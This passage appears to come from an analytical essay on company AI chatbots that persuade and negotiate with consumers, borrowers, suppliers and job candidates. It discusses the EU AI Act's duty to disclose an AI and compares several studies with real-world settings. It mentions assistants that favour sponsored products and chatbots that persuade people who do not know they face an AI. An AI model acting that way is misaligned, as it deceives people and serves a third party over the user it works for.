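Help from a customer's own AI assistant should reduce the advantage of a company's AI, at least if the assistant is good and works in the customer's interest. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents running a stronger model got better prices, which suggests that customers with weaker assistants could still get worse deals. An assistant may also favour sponsored products, in which case its advice would serve a seller's interests. Deng's unfinished trial on Xianyu could provide evidence about buyers with AI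 help.

### What companies in Europe have to disclose

Some of the experiments show what an AI can do when people don't know it is an AI. In the European Union, companies now have limited scope to use those results, because Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

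A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed parts of the AI Act, causing some confusion about what applies. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that it deferred only certain duties under Article 50 and that most are already in force. EY gives 2 December 2026 as one of the later deadlines, by which existing providers of generative AI must meet the requirements for labelling content. Labelling content is different from telling customers that they are talking to an AI.

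Breaking the rules can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI's output, so an American retailer with French customers can't avoid it just by running its chatbot from the United States.

The undisclosed loan chatbot's success is therefore of little practical use to a lender in the EU. The relevant result is the 80% drop in purchases after disclosure at the start of the call, though the technology was older. The duty to disclose may change much less for political persuasion. When Chen and colleagues had Claude identify itself as either a human or an AI, the difference in persuasion was zero immediately afterwards and close to zero five weeks later.

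A shop could also comply with the duty to identify its chatbot as an AI without telling customers what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's instructions weakened persuasion, while the AI label alone did not.

### Four encounters

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the closest study to a retail chatbot. Its participants used current language models to choose from a real catalogue, and it measured their choices rather than their opinions. The largest gap is that nobody spent their own money. A chatbot's ability to redirect people who have already decided to buy probably carries over fairly well, because it doesn't have to make them want a product. Its effect on prices is unknown because the participants couldn't haggle.

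Choi and colleagues studied debt-collection calls to borrowers who owed real money and were free not to answer. Their AI followed a script, which is the largest gap between their study and a debt call made by a language model. The results carry over even less well to retention calls, in which a company tries to keep a customer who wants to cancel, because that customer can often switch to a competitor, whereas a borrower can't escape an existing debt by switching lenders. The Chinese loan-renewal calls are more like retention calls, but they also used an older chatbot.

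The experiment by Herold and colleagues is the closest to a real supplier negotiation, because their chatbot bought from people playing suppliers, some of them professional negotiators. But these participants had no factory to keep running or relationship to protect. Real suppliers can take a week to reply, ask colleagues or another AI for help, and raise their prices next year. I expect this to reduce the gain from a competitive chatbot over the life of a contract, though a small supplier that depends on one large customer may have to accept that customer's terms anyway. Walmart's reported savings don't show how much a chatbot gains with real suppliers, because there is no human buyer to compare them with.

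The job-offer case in *PieArena* is the best available guide to negotiating a salary with an employer's AI. Business students did about as well as GPT-5, with a wide margin of error, but their course had just taught them to negotiate and required them to do it. A real candidate can accept the first offer, and many people avoid negotiating. An employer's AI might therefore affect pay most through the first number it names and whether it invites a reply. Candidates would also work for the employer afterwards, so some may ask for less to avoid seeming difficult. An employer could test these effects by randomly assigning candidates to receive their offer from a recruiter or a disclosed AI, then recording how many ask for more, how many accept, what they are paid and whether they are still there a year later.
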